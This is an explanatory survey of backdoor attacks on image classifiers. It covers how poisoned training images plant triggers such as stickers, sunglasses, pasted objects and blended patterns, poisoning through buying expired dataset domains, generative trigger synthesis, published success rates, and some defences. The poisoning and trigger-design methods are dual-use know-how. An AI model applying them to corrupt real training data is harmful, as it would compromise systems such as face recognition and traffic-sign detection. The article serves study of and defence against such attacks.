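# Visible backdoor triggers in image classifiers, and how they differ from invisible ones

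## What a backdoor trigger is, and what makes one visible

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes an image classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in a picture. Otherwise, the classifier behaves normally. Attackers usually plant the rule by adding a few altered pictures, most of them with false labels, to the classifier's training images. Some triggers are things anyone can see, such as glasses on a face or a rainbow behind an aeroplane, and they escape suspicion because they look like part of the scene. Others are changes to pixel values too slight for a viewer to notice. Research on backdoors in deep neural networks began in 2017, and the first experiments used visible objects, including a sticker on a stop sign and a pair of sunglasses.

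### How poisoned images get into training

An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, which number in the millions for a deep network. It takes an image $x$, a grid of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is its prediction. For an image with label $y$, the loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ gets smaller as the probability the network gives $y$ gets higher. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of these losses over a collection of labeled images as small as possible.

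That procedure doesn't check whether a label is true. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", training adjusts the weights to make the network more likely to classify that picture as "dog", just as it would for a picture of a real dog. So an attacker who can get pictures into the training set can influence what the network learns.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) separates full control, where the attacker trains the network, from partial control, where the attacker only adds material to a training set that somebody else uses in good faith. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) started with full control. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so people outsource it to a cloud provider, or download a trained network and adapt it to their own task. They can measure how well the weights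 they receive perform, but they cannot see what data the provider trained on.

Partial control is easier for an attacker to get. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, imagined an insider on the team that collects photographs for, say, a face-recognition system that opens office doors. This attacker knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the training data. An outsider may also be able to mount the attack. Developers need so many images that they gather them from as many sources as they can, and Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, point out that some of those sources could be attackers. A crowdworker who supplies or labels pictures for pay would be well placed to do this.

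Attackers can also poison scraped data. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or class label, and everyone who uses the list downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and change the images they serve. In many popular datasets, enough domains had expired to give a buyer control of a modest fraction of the dataset. The attacker can create a mislabelled image without editing any labels, for example by putting a picture of a cat at an address that the list labels as a dog.

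In most of the attacks that follow, the poisoned images carry the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, every altered image keeps its correct label, so the attacker relies on the alteration alone.

### One loss, two lessons

Suppose the training set holds $n_c$ clean images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and $n_p$ poisoned images $\tilde{x}_j$, which carry the trigger and the label $t$ that the attacker wants. Training then looks for the weights

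$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{n_c} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{n_p} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), t) \right].$$

The goal is to find weights that give both the right answer on clean images and the answer $t$ on images with the trigger. Guo and colleagues split the sum into a clean term and a poisoned term only to make the effect easy to see. An honest trainer with a poisoned dataset minimises one ordinary sum with the usual loss and doesn't know that it has two parts.

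The clean and poisoned loss terms hardly conflict, because they are computed on different images. Suppose a training set has 5,000 correctly labelled cat images and 150 cat images that carry a trigger and the label "dog". Weights that produce "dog" only when the trigger is present lower the poisoned term and barely raise the clean one. Weights that shift every cat towards "dog" would lower the poisoned term a little but raise the clean term a lot. The trigger is an easy feature to use because it is the only thing the 150 poisoned images share and the other 5,000 lack.

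Gu and colleagues explained the idea with a thought experiment involving two networks side by side. One classifies the image, the other looks only for the trigger, and a final layer overrides the classifier whenever the trigger is present. An attacker cannot deliver this design because the customer specifies the network's architecture, so they tested whether a single ordinary network could imitate it through its weights alone. A network trained on handwritten digits did so, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Across all 90 pairs of digits, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and the error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%.

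A backdoored model therefore passes ordinary tests. A careful customer holds back some labelled images and accepts the model if its accuracy on them is high enough. Those images contain no trigger, so the test measures only what the model learned from the clean term. Older poisoning attacks mostly aimed to make a model worse, which made them easier to detect. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data caused a target class to be misclassified 99% of the time, which a validation test would reveal.

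### The measures, on one example

In one experiment, Xiang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They pasted a small picture of a bug into 150 images of cats, labelled the results "dog", and added them to the training set.

The source class, the true class of the images that receive the trigger, is "cat". The target class, to which the attacker wants them assigned, is "dog". The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training set:

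$$\rho = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c} = \frac{150}{50{,}150} \approx 0.3\%.$$

Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test images without the trigger. Here it was 87.0%, or 8,700 of the 10,000 images, against 86.7% for the same kind of network trained without the poison. The backdoor did not improve accuracy, since two training runs can be expected to differ by about thirty images. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the target class. Here it was 99.3%. Of 1,000 test cats with a bug added, the classifier labeled about 993 as dogs.

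A poisoning rate of 0.3% across the training set is a much larger share of the target class, because all the poisoned images carry the same label. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 150 poisoned images added to "dog" make up nearly 3% of the 5,150 images with that label. Papers also calculate the success rate differently, so small differences between their results mean little. Guo and colleagues leave out images of the target class, since classifying a dog as "dog" doesn't show that the attack worked. The formula in a more recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses the whole test set. Taken literally, it would give a perfect classifier with no backdoor a 10% success rate on ten equally large classes. Chen and colleagues use a stricter criterion than most, counting a face as recognised only if the network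 assigns it a probability above 0.85.

An attack may also have many source classes, up to all classes except the target. Some attacks have no particular target and are meant only to make the classifier give wrong answers.

### Two families of trigger

Xiang and colleagues sort triggers by whether a person could see them. A perceptible trigger is a seemingly innocuous object in the scene, such as a bird in the sky or glasses on a face. One of their pictures shows a chihuahua with a tennis ball added and the label "Abyssinian", a breed of cat. To insert such an object digitally, the attacker replaces some of the image's pixels with those of the object. An imperceptible trigger is usually a perturbation, a fixed pattern of small numbers that the attacker adds to the pixel values. The attacker keeps the pattern's overall size under a limit so that the altered image looks like the original.

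A good perceptible trigger has to be scene-plausible, meaning that the object is placed where such a thing could naturally be. Earlier experiments on detecting backdoors used a patch of noise and a Firefox icon, and Xiang and colleagues object that a person would pick out either one as foreign. The choice of trigger therefore depends on the source class. A bird in flight suits a class whose pictures mostly show sky, but is useless for one photographed under water. An attacker with an imperceptible trigger can choose source classes freely.

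The difference between visible and invisible triggers is a matter of degree. Xiang and colleagues call a single altered pixel "imperceptible", though anyone who enlarges the picture can find it. Faint overlays can be visible or invisible, depending on the pattern as well as its strength. Other authors sort triggers by how the attacker inserts them. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), for instance, lists local patches, patterns blended into the image, and dynamic triggers that change with each input. Glasses are hard to classify in such schemes. Abbasi and colleagues give them as an example of a "semantic" trigger but discuss Chen and colleagues' glasses under patches. Sorting triggers by what people see is more useful for judging whether a human inspector would object to a picture.

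Much of the later work tried to hide the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) describes a series of methods that slightly warp the image, embed a hidden string in it, coarsen its colours or alter its frequency content. But *DETOUR* (2026) still uses a visible object, an ordinary mug photographed from several angles, as the trigger for an object detector, which locates the things in a picture as well as naming them. Part of the appeal is that a mug only has to be placed in the scene. *CIS-BA* (2025) notes that most backdoor research on image classification has relied on digital triggers, which require someone to edit the image.

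### Stickers and sunglasses, 2017

After the handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues turned to American traffic signs. They took a detector that sorts signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and poisoned its training images with a picture the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Poisoned stop signs carried the label "speed limit". The results, in per cent:

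| Trigger in training | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Yellow square | 90.3 | 89.3 | 82.9 |
| Bomb | 94.2 | 87.1 | 76.3 |
| Flower | 93.7 | 90.2 | 84.7 |

Gu and colleagues concluded that the backdoored networks' average accuracy was close enough to the honest network's for them to pass validation. The averages support this, but the last column shows that accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the target class, fell in all three cases, and by twelve points with the bomb. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect for each class might have become suspicious. Later attacks use far less poisoned data and cause fewer such drops.

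They also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph shows only that such an error is possible. The backdoor also survived some retraining. After they adapted the network from American to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

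In the same year, Chen and colleagues tested their weaker attacker on face recognition, using a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. For the trigger, which they call a key, they picked a picture of purple sunglasses from the internet more or less at random. They pasted it onto faces and labelled those faces as one target person. With 57 such images in the training set, the network identified faces wearing the sunglasses as the target about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, against 97.83% for a network trained on clean data. A different pair of glasses had a success rate of zero.

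Fifty-seven poisoned images in 600,000 is about one in ten thousand, a ratio that has become a standard illustration of how little poisoned data a backdoor needs. The ratio makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it is. The dataset averages fewer than 470 images per person, so the 57 additions would be around a tenth of the training images labeled with a typical target's name. One dishonest employee could still easily add 57 photographs.

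### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, though people often confuse the two. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a finished, honestly trained network gets it wrong. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) defines it through the search for a small perturbation $\delta$ such that $f_\theta(x+\delta) \neq f_\theta(x)$. The attack changes only the test image and leaves the weights $\theta$ as they were. NIST, the American standards agency, also separates the two in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, listing altered inputs under "evasion" and corrupted training data under "poisoning".

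Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models". They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features of an input and treat them specially. An adversarial attacker normally needs the target network, or a similar one, to compute a perturbation. Xiang and colleagues think that stealing a model is harder than becoming a malicious contributor of data. But a backdoor attacker has to act before training, while an adversarial attacker can act years later.

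Glasses make the difference concrete, since researchers have used them for both. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, assumed an attacker who cannot poison the training data. They printed coloured eyeglass frames on glossy paper, for about $0.22 a pair, and fixed them to real glasses. To find the colours for an impersonation they took a set $X$ of photographs of the wearer and solved, in essence,

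$$r^* = \arg\min_r \sum_{x \in X} L(f_\theta(x + r), t),$$

where $r$ is the change to the frame's pixels and $t$ the person to impersonate. Two further terms favoured smooth patterns and colours that a printer can reproduce. Set beside the training loss above, the formula has the same aim, a high probability for $t$. But here the minimisation runs over the pattern while the weights stay fixed. With a backdoor it runs over the weights while the pattern stays fixed, and so the pattern can be anything, including something from a shop.

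Each of the three wearers therefore needed a separate frame design for each of the two networks and each of the two goals (to pass for someone else, or just to go unrecognised). Results for impersonation varied widely. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his images, while another passed for the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%.

Chen and colleagues contrast their glasses with this work by noting that theirs can be commodities, and that different people who know the key can wear the same pair. With real glasses in front of a camera, however, the attack worked better for some of their volunteers than for others. Adversarial glasses also need not be specific to one wearer. *FACESEC*, a later framework for testing face recognition, covers universal attacks as well as individual ones. The lasting difference is that the backdoor is in the training photographs, while adversarial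 frames are computed against a particular network's weights. If a company retrains its network from scratch on the same photographs, the frames may stop working, but the new network learns the backdoor.

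## Placing an object in an image with a mask

To paste an object into a photograph, an attacker has to decide which pixels it will cover and what values to put there. Xiang and colleagues write both decisions in one formula:

$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1-m) + v \odot m, \qquad m_{ij} \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered one. The visible pattern $v$ is a grid with the same height and width as $x$ that contains a picture of the object. The mask $m$ is a grid of the same size, with a 1 at each pixel the object covers and a 0 everywhere else, and $m_{ij}$ is its entry in row $i$ and column $j$. The grid $1-m$ is the mask with its zeros and ones swapped. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

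Suppose a row of five pixels shows a pale wall, and a dark bug covers three of them. In a grayscale image, 0 is black and 1 is white.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ (wall) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $v$ (bug) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| $m$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x \odot (1-m)$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| $v \odot m$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
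| $\tilde{x}$ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The first product sets the wall's pixels to zero where the bug will go, the second keeps only the bug's pixels, and the sum is an image of the wall with the bug on it. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the same mask applies to all three.

Subtracting $x$ from both sides gives the change at each pixel, $\tilde{x} - x = m \odot (v - x)$. In the example, the covered pixels change by −0.6, −0.7 and −0.4. On a dark wall with the value 0.2 throughout, the same bug would change them by 0, −0.1 and +0.1. The object looks the same in every picture, but the numerical change depends on what was behind it. With an additive perturbation $u$, the attacker adds the same small numbers to every image, so the resulting pixel values depend on the original image. The mask formula also puts no limit on the size of the change,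 so an attacker who uses it relies on the object looking ordinary.

Chen and colleagues had published the same operation three years earlier under the name "accessory injection". They start from a picture $k$ of an accessory and call its transparent region $R(k)$, meaning all the pixels where the face should show. The altered image is then

$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = \begin{cases} k_{ij} & \text{if } (i,j) \notin R(k), \\ x_{ij} & \text{if } (i,j) \in R(k). \end{cases}$$

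If $v = k$ and $m$ is 0 inside $R(k)$ and 1 outside it, this becomes the mask formula. A mask with values between 0 and 1 would make the glasses partly transparent.

### Finding a believable place

The two papers differ in what the mask depends on. Chen and colleagues' region $R(k)$ depends only on the accessory. This worked because they used a dataset of already aligned faces, so the eyes should be in roughly the same place in each picture. Xiang and colleagues write the mask as $m(x)$ because in ordinary photographs a believable position differs from one image to the next. Sunglasses have to sit on the eyes, and a rainbow has to be in the sky. Strictly speaking, $v$ has to shift along with $m$, or the mask would select a part of $v$ that doesn't contain the object.

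Some experiments on detecting backdoors have put the object in the same corner every time, which is easier. Xiang and colleagues object that a simple check of pixel values across the training set could then expose the attack, because that corner would hold the same values in many images. A backdoor trained with a fixed position may also fail if the object later appears somewhere else.

Their own method took a good deal of manual work. They generated many candidate images with the object in random positions, then looked through them and kept those in which it seemed to belong. They placed every pair of sunglasses by hand instead. They did not polish the results further because their subject was detection, and they remark that making a digital paste look innocent can be much harder than putting a real object in front of the camera. In the early experiments, they used objects that could have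 passed as part of a scene but did not always place them where they looked natural.

The object has to look natural in images from the source class, as a bird does in images with sky. Few objects look natural in every class of a varied dataset, so Xiang and colleagues used a single source class for each of their main attacks.

The object needs to fit the scene only if someone might inspect the training data, because the network learns just as well from implausible pictures. Xiang and colleagues showed this by repeating three attacks with 20 poisoned images from each of the nine non-target classes. They pasted the rainbow at random onto frogs, dogs and cats, mostly in pictures with no sky, and it worked on 98.7% of test images. The bug worked on 98.0% and the butterfly on 95.3%.

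### Nine objects in five datasets

The main attacks of Xiang and colleagues use small objects at the edge of the picture (the bug and the butterfly), a large irregular object (the rainbow), scattered objects whose masks consist of several pieces (the bullet holes), and an object that hides part of what the classifier needs to see (the sunglasses). Besides CIFAR-10, they used the related 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, photographs of six breeds from the Oxford-IIIT pet dataset, house numbers from SVHN, and photographs of 33 celebrities from PubFig. The fourth column below gives the share of the target class's training images that are poisoned, which the paper does not report. The shares in the last three rows are calculated on the assumption that the target class is of average size.

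| Object and dataset | Source → target | Poisoned images | Share of target class (%) | Success rate (%) | Clean accuracy with / without backdoor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug, CIFAR-10 | cat → dog | 150 | 3 | 99.3 | 87.0 / 86.7 |
| Butterfly, CIFAR-10 | deer → horse | 150 | 3 | 98.0 | 86.9 / 88.1 |
| Rainbow, CIFAR-10 | airplane → bird | 150 | 3 | 96.4 | 86.8 / 86.7 |
| Bug and butterfly, CIFAR-10 | frog → bird | 150 | 3 | 98.0 | 87.0 / 87.6 |
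| Gas tank, CIFAR-10 | truck → automobile | 150 | 3 | 97.9 | 89.1 / 87.9 |
| Marmot, CIFAR-100 | road → bed | 100 | 17 | 92.0 | 71.7 / 71.9 |
| Tennis ball, Oxford-IIIT | chihuahua → Abyssinian | 50 | 25 | 84.0 | 90.0 / 88.7 |
| Bullet holes, SVHN | 3 → 8 | 500 | 6 | 91.4 | 90.1 / 89.2 |
| Sunglasses, PubFig | Barack Obama → Cristiano Ronaldo | 40 | 32 | 93.3 | 77.0 / 76.0 |

Clean accuracy went up in six cases and down in three. The largest drop, 1.2 points with the butterfly, looks like ordinary variation between training runs. Four of the CIFAR-10 attacks used the same network design, and the accuracy of the clean versions of that network ranged from 86.7% to 88.1%.

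The success rates in the smaller datasets are too rough to show that a tennis ball is a worse trigger than a pair of sunglasses. The pet test set has 300 images in six classes, or about 50 chihuahuas, so 84.0% is 42 of them. The celebrity test set has 495 images of 33 people, so about 15 would be of Obama, and 93.3% is 14 out of 15. One more or one fewer success would have changed that rate by nearly seven points.

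The researchers prepared the test images differently from the training images. There were too many to sort by hand, so a program placed every object except the sunglasses at random. Many of the test pictures must show a rainbow or a marmot in a place where it could not be. This makes the result stronger in one respect, since the trigger worked wherever it landed. But the reported results are averages over all positions, and an attacker would use only the believable ones.

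### Fifty-seven images in proportion

With 57 poisoned images and medium-sized glasses as the trigger, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. Black-framed reading glasses worked about as well as the purple sunglasses. Chen and colleagues trained all nine layers of the network, DeepID, from scratch on the poisoned data.

In a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, the 57 poisoned images are about 0.01% of the total, but about 11% of the images labeled as the target if the target has an average number of images. Both figures are slightly low, because the 600,000 images include some that Chen and colleagues set aside for testing and for making the poison. The 11% figure is also only a guide, because some people have far more images than others.

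Someone who checks 1,000 random images from the whole dataset has about a 9% chance of finding at least one poisoned picture, while someone who checks 100 pictures of the target person should expect to find eleven. But the inspector doesn't know who the target is, and checking 20 pictures of each person means looking at more than 25,000 to find about two poisoned ones. Counting labels wouldn't help either. Chen and colleagues rejected that defence because the class sizes were already so uneven that a few dozen extra pictures would not stand out.

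The poisoned share of the target's class affects training more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset, because Chen and colleagues drew 90 images of each person for every pass through the data, 115,470 in all. This kept people with many photographs from dominating. For a target with an average number of pictures, about 10 of that person's 90 images would be poisoned. The number would be about 33 for a target with only 100 pictures, and two or three for a target with 2,000. Training ran for 450 passes, so for an average target the network was trained on poisoned images some 4,400 times, and on each one about 77 times. The network was therefore trained on the poison often, even though it is a tiny part of the dataset, and the attack would probably be harder against someone with thousands of photographs.

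Chen and colleagues also attacked VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million pictures of celebrities. To imitate a developer who has a large supply of clean images, they kept the first 37 layers fixed and retrained only the last on the poisoned data. With the purple sunglasses, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate of 86.30%, and 230 gave 93.13%. For an average target, these poisoned images made up about 20% and 33% of the class. Accuracy on clean faces did not drop.

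It is a little surprising that this works at all. The last layer computes a score for each person $c$ as

$$s_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c,$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that the first 37 layers produce for the image, and the poisoned data can change only the weights $w_c$ and $b_c$. For the sunglasses to raise the target's score on everyone's face, they must already have a consistent effect on $h(x)$. Layers that had never processed a poisoned image therefore responded to sunglasses in a way the attacker could use, perhaps because some of the celebrities wore them. An everyday object has an advantage here, in that a network trained on everyday photographs may already have features for it.

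### From pasting to generating

Placing objects by hand is impractical for large datasets. Yang, La and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets*, calculate that poisoning 5% of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, would take 65,000 pictures containing the object. To avoid adding objects, *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes searching existing collections for objects that already appear in photographs of several classes, so that the attacker only has to change labels. The placement is perfectly realistic because the object was in the original scene, but the attacker can use only objects that the photographers happened to capture.

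Generative image editors, which take a picture and an instruction such as "add a red flower" and return a new picture, offer more freedom. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, used them to automate what Xiang and colleagues had done by hand. They call the result a VSSC trigger, after the last four adjectives in the title. They object to pasting because it looks unnatural and every copy of the object is identical.

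The researchers first give a language model the names of the classes and ask for common objects that would look natural with them. They then test each candidate by having the editor insert it into a sample of images, and keep it only if enough attempts succeed. They chose a red flower and a harness for a set of dog photographs, and nuts and a strawberry for pictures of food. The editor inserts the chosen object into each image the attacker wants to poison, and a second model that can answer questions about pictures checks whether the object is there and fits the background. If not, the program changes the editor's settings and tries again, dropping the image after a set number of failures.

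In the notation of the mask formula, the pattern now depends on the image as well as the mask does:

$$\tilde{x} \approx x \odot (1 - m(x)) + v(x) \odot m(x).$$

The formula holds only approximately because the editor produces a whole new picture and may alter pixels away from the object. The bigger difference is that Xiang and colleagues used the same picture of a bug every time, while the trigger here is a kind of object, "red flower", and no two of the flowers need to share a pixel. The network has to learn what the flowers have in common, and it did so well enough that roughly nine in ten or more test images edited the same way set off the backdoor.

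A language model given only the class names has no information about what is in a particular photograph, so Yang and colleagues showed the images themselves to a model and asked for five suitable objects to add to each. A book, for example, suits a room but not a stretch of water. They then counted how often each suggestion came up. They considered anything below 10% out of place, and advised against anything above 50% because an object that regularly appears with the subject would set off the backdoor by accident and reveal it. "Book" fell between these limits for all five of their classes (dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs).

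Some of the automatically edited pictures lacked the object, or even the main subject, and others had unnatural parts that a person might notice. Yang and colleagues also count "blanket" among the model's illogical suggestions for dogs, though a blanket is a plausible object to find near a dog. Their success rates on edited images, 75.6 to 80.2%, were lower than those of most pasted objects, even though they poisoned 5 or 10% of the data. When they generated whole pictures from text, the rates rose to between 88.0 and 98.5%. They attribute the difference mainly to the object's size, since the editor tended to add a small ball or a book in the background, while the generator put a large one in the foreground.

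Later work gives the attacker more control over where the object goes and what it looks like, mostly in tasks other than classification. *DiffPhysBA* (2024) attacks systems that recognise the same pedestrian on different cameras. It uses one such system to guide an image generator towards realistic additions to a person's appearance, which the attacker can later carry as a real object. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) attacks the software that finds lane markings for self-driving cars. It first uses a segmentation model, which divides a picture into regions, to find the road, where an object such as a traffic cone or a patch of mud could plausibly be. It then compares 100 to 400 positions on the road and chooses the one where changes to the pixels would affect the lane detector most. Measuring this effect requires a network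 of the same design as the victim's, so the attacker has to know much more than Chen and colleagues' attacker did.

A diffusion model then fills in the chosen spot. Such a model makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step, and it works on a compressed version of the image, $z$. At every second step Liao and colleagues apply what is in essence the mask formula again:

$$z_{\text{next}} = (1 - M) \odot z_{\text{keep}} + M \odot D(z),$$

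where $M$ marks the spot, $D(z)$ is the model's latest output, and $z_{\text{keep}}$ holds the values to preserve outside it. In the steps between, the model works on the whole picture, so that the object and its surroundings can adjust to each other. That freedom caused damage nearby, including bent lane markings and incomplete vehicles, until they added two penalties for changing the lanes and the rest of the scene.

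Two studies from 2026 don't use generated objects. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* aims to make a detector report a deadly death cap as an edible mushroom. A segmentation model outlines the mushroom in each picture, and the trigger is a circle of fixed size in the mushroom's dominant colour. The circle doesn't belong in the scene, but it is hard to see against a background of the same colour. *DETOUR* uses photographs of an ordinary mug, pasted at many positions and sizes. The photographs and resizing provide the variety that Wang and colleagues got from an image editor.

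Defenders can use masked replacement too. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) divide a suspicious picture into regions, replace one region at a time with generated background, and run the classifier again after each replacement. If the prediction changes, they treat that region as a possible trigger. They then replace all such regions at once. In their best case, this cut the attack success rate to 1.16%. Removing the main subject would also change the prediction, so they skip regions above a certain size. A tennis ball would probably fall below that limit, but a rainbow across the whole sky might not.

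## Blending a trigger into an image

Pasting an object into a photograph discards the pixels underneath it. Chen and colleagues also tried mixing the two, as if someone had printed the trigger on a transparent sheet and laid it over the picture. If the pattern $v$ is as large as the image, every pixel becomes a weighted average:

$$\tilde{x} = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)x.$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ is the trigger's share of the mixture, from 0 (absent) to 1 (opaque). Any picture can be the trigger. Chen and colleagues used a cartoon of Hello Kitty and a square of random pixel values.

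Whole-image blending suits image files better than cameras, because an attacker standing in front of a lens can't easily tint everything it records. So Chen and colleagues added a version that blends only the pixels an accessory covers:

$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha v_{ij} + (1-\alpha)x_{ij} & \text{if } m_{ij} = 1, \\ x_{ij} & \text{if } m_{ij} = 0. \end{cases}$$

They call this "blended accessory injection". A single formula covers it along with pasting and whole-image blending:

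$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1-\alpha m) + \alpha v \odot m.$$

Where the mask $m$ is 0, the formula leaves $x$ unchanged, and where $m$ is 1, it gives the weighted average. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the pasting formula, and a mask of all ones gives the whole-image blend. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) writes the same operation with three terms, $x \odot (1-m) + (1-\alpha)(x \odot m) + \alpha (v \odot m)$. The first two terms add up to $x \odot (1-\alpha m)$.

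Suppose a pixel of skin has the value 0.80 and the dark frame of a pair of glasses has the value 0.10.

| $\alpha$ | From the frame, $\alpha v$ | From the skin, $(1-\alpha)x$ | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.784 | 0.786 | −0.014 |

At a blend ratio $\alpha$ of 1, the trigger completely covers the skin. At 0.2 the skin is somewhat darker, and at 0.02 the difference is about four of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The change to the image is $\alpha m \odot (v - x)$. Since all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, blending never changes a pixel by more than $\alpha$.

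### Faint in training, opaque in use

The blend ratio in the poisoned training images can differ from the ratio in the test image meant to fool the finished classifier. A small training ratio $\alpha_{\text{train}}$ is safer because someone may look through the training data. There may be nobody checking the images at test time, so the attacker can use a large test ratio $\alpha_{\text{test}}$, which makes the attack more likely to succeed. With glasses as the trigger, Chen and colleagues set $\alpha_{\text{train}} = 0.2$ and $\alpha_{\text{test}} = 1$, so the glasses are faint in the training images but solid in the test images, as they would be if the attacker wore a real pair.

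It may seem odd that a network trained on a faint pattern responds even more strongly to an opaque one. A linear classifier, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of pixel values, makes the reason easy to see. Let $S(x)$ be the score of the target class minus the score of the image's true class, so that a positive value means the attack has worked. For a whole-image blend,

$$S(\tilde{x}) = \alpha S(v) + (1-\alpha) S(x).$$

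On a clean image, $S(x)$ is negative. If training on the poisoned images has made $S(v)$ positive, raising $\alpha$ adds evidence for the target and removes evidence for the true class. For example, if $S(x) = -3$ and $S(v) = 9$, the total is $-3 + 12\alpha$, which is −1.8 at $\alpha = 0.1$, −0.6 at 0.2 and +3 at 0.5. The prediction flips at $\alpha = 0.25$. Other images flip at other values of $\alpha$, so the attack success rate rises with $\alpha$.

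Deep networks aren't linear, but Chen and colleagues' results fit this account. In every setting they tried, the attack succeeded more often as the test ratio rose. When they gave the poisoned networks the pattern by itself, equivalent to a test ratio of 1, the networks always predicted the target.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, work out the theory for linear classifiers with two classes, idealised data and a trigger that the attacker adds to the image. Their success rate is

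$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s\,h_u - h_\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $s$ is the strength of the trigger at test time, $h_u$ measures how strongly the trained weights respond to the trigger, $h_\mu$ how strongly they respond to the real difference between the classes, and $\sigma$ how widely the scores are spread. The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when $s\,h_u = h_\mu$. Training fixes everything except $s$. As long as the weights respond to the trigger at all, a stronger one at test time works better.

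Flynn and colleagues prove that, if the trigger's strength at test time is fixed, strengthening it in the training images increases the weights' response to it only up to a point, after which the response declines. The attack's success rate also peaks. Poisoned images with a very strong trigger are so easy to classify that their loss soon falls close to zero, and then they hardly affect the weights. An ordinary deep network, ResNet-18, showed the same peak when they trained it on two CIFAR-10 classes with a two-by-two-pixel trigger in the corner. So making the training trigger fainter doesn't always make the attack less effective, and may make it more effective.

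### Hello Kitty and noise

Chen and colleagues tested whole-image blending with between 115 and 1,154 face photographs from outside the training and test sets. They blended the pattern into each photograph, labelled them all as one randomly chosen person, and trained DeepID on the poisoned data. They then blended the pattern into every face in the clean dataset and measured success by counting how many the network assigned to that person. The table gives their results, in per cent, for the smallest and largest numbers of poisoned images. They did not test Hello Kitty at a ratio of 0.5.

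| Pattern | $\alpha_{\text{train}}$ | Poisoned images | Success at $\alpha_{\text{test}} = 0.1$ | At 0.2 | At 0.5 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.26 | 83.00 | – | 97.26 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 1,154 | 94.01 | 99.92 | – | 95.59 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24.20 | 75.44 | – | 97.73 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 1,154 | 94.19 | 99.99 | – | 97.22 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.38 | 38.48 | 68.88 | 97.81 |
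| Noise | 0.1 | 1,154 | 44.90 | 95.63 | 100 | 96.91 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.83 | 53.74 | 97.43 | 97.82 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.17 | 93.15 | 100 | 97.72 |

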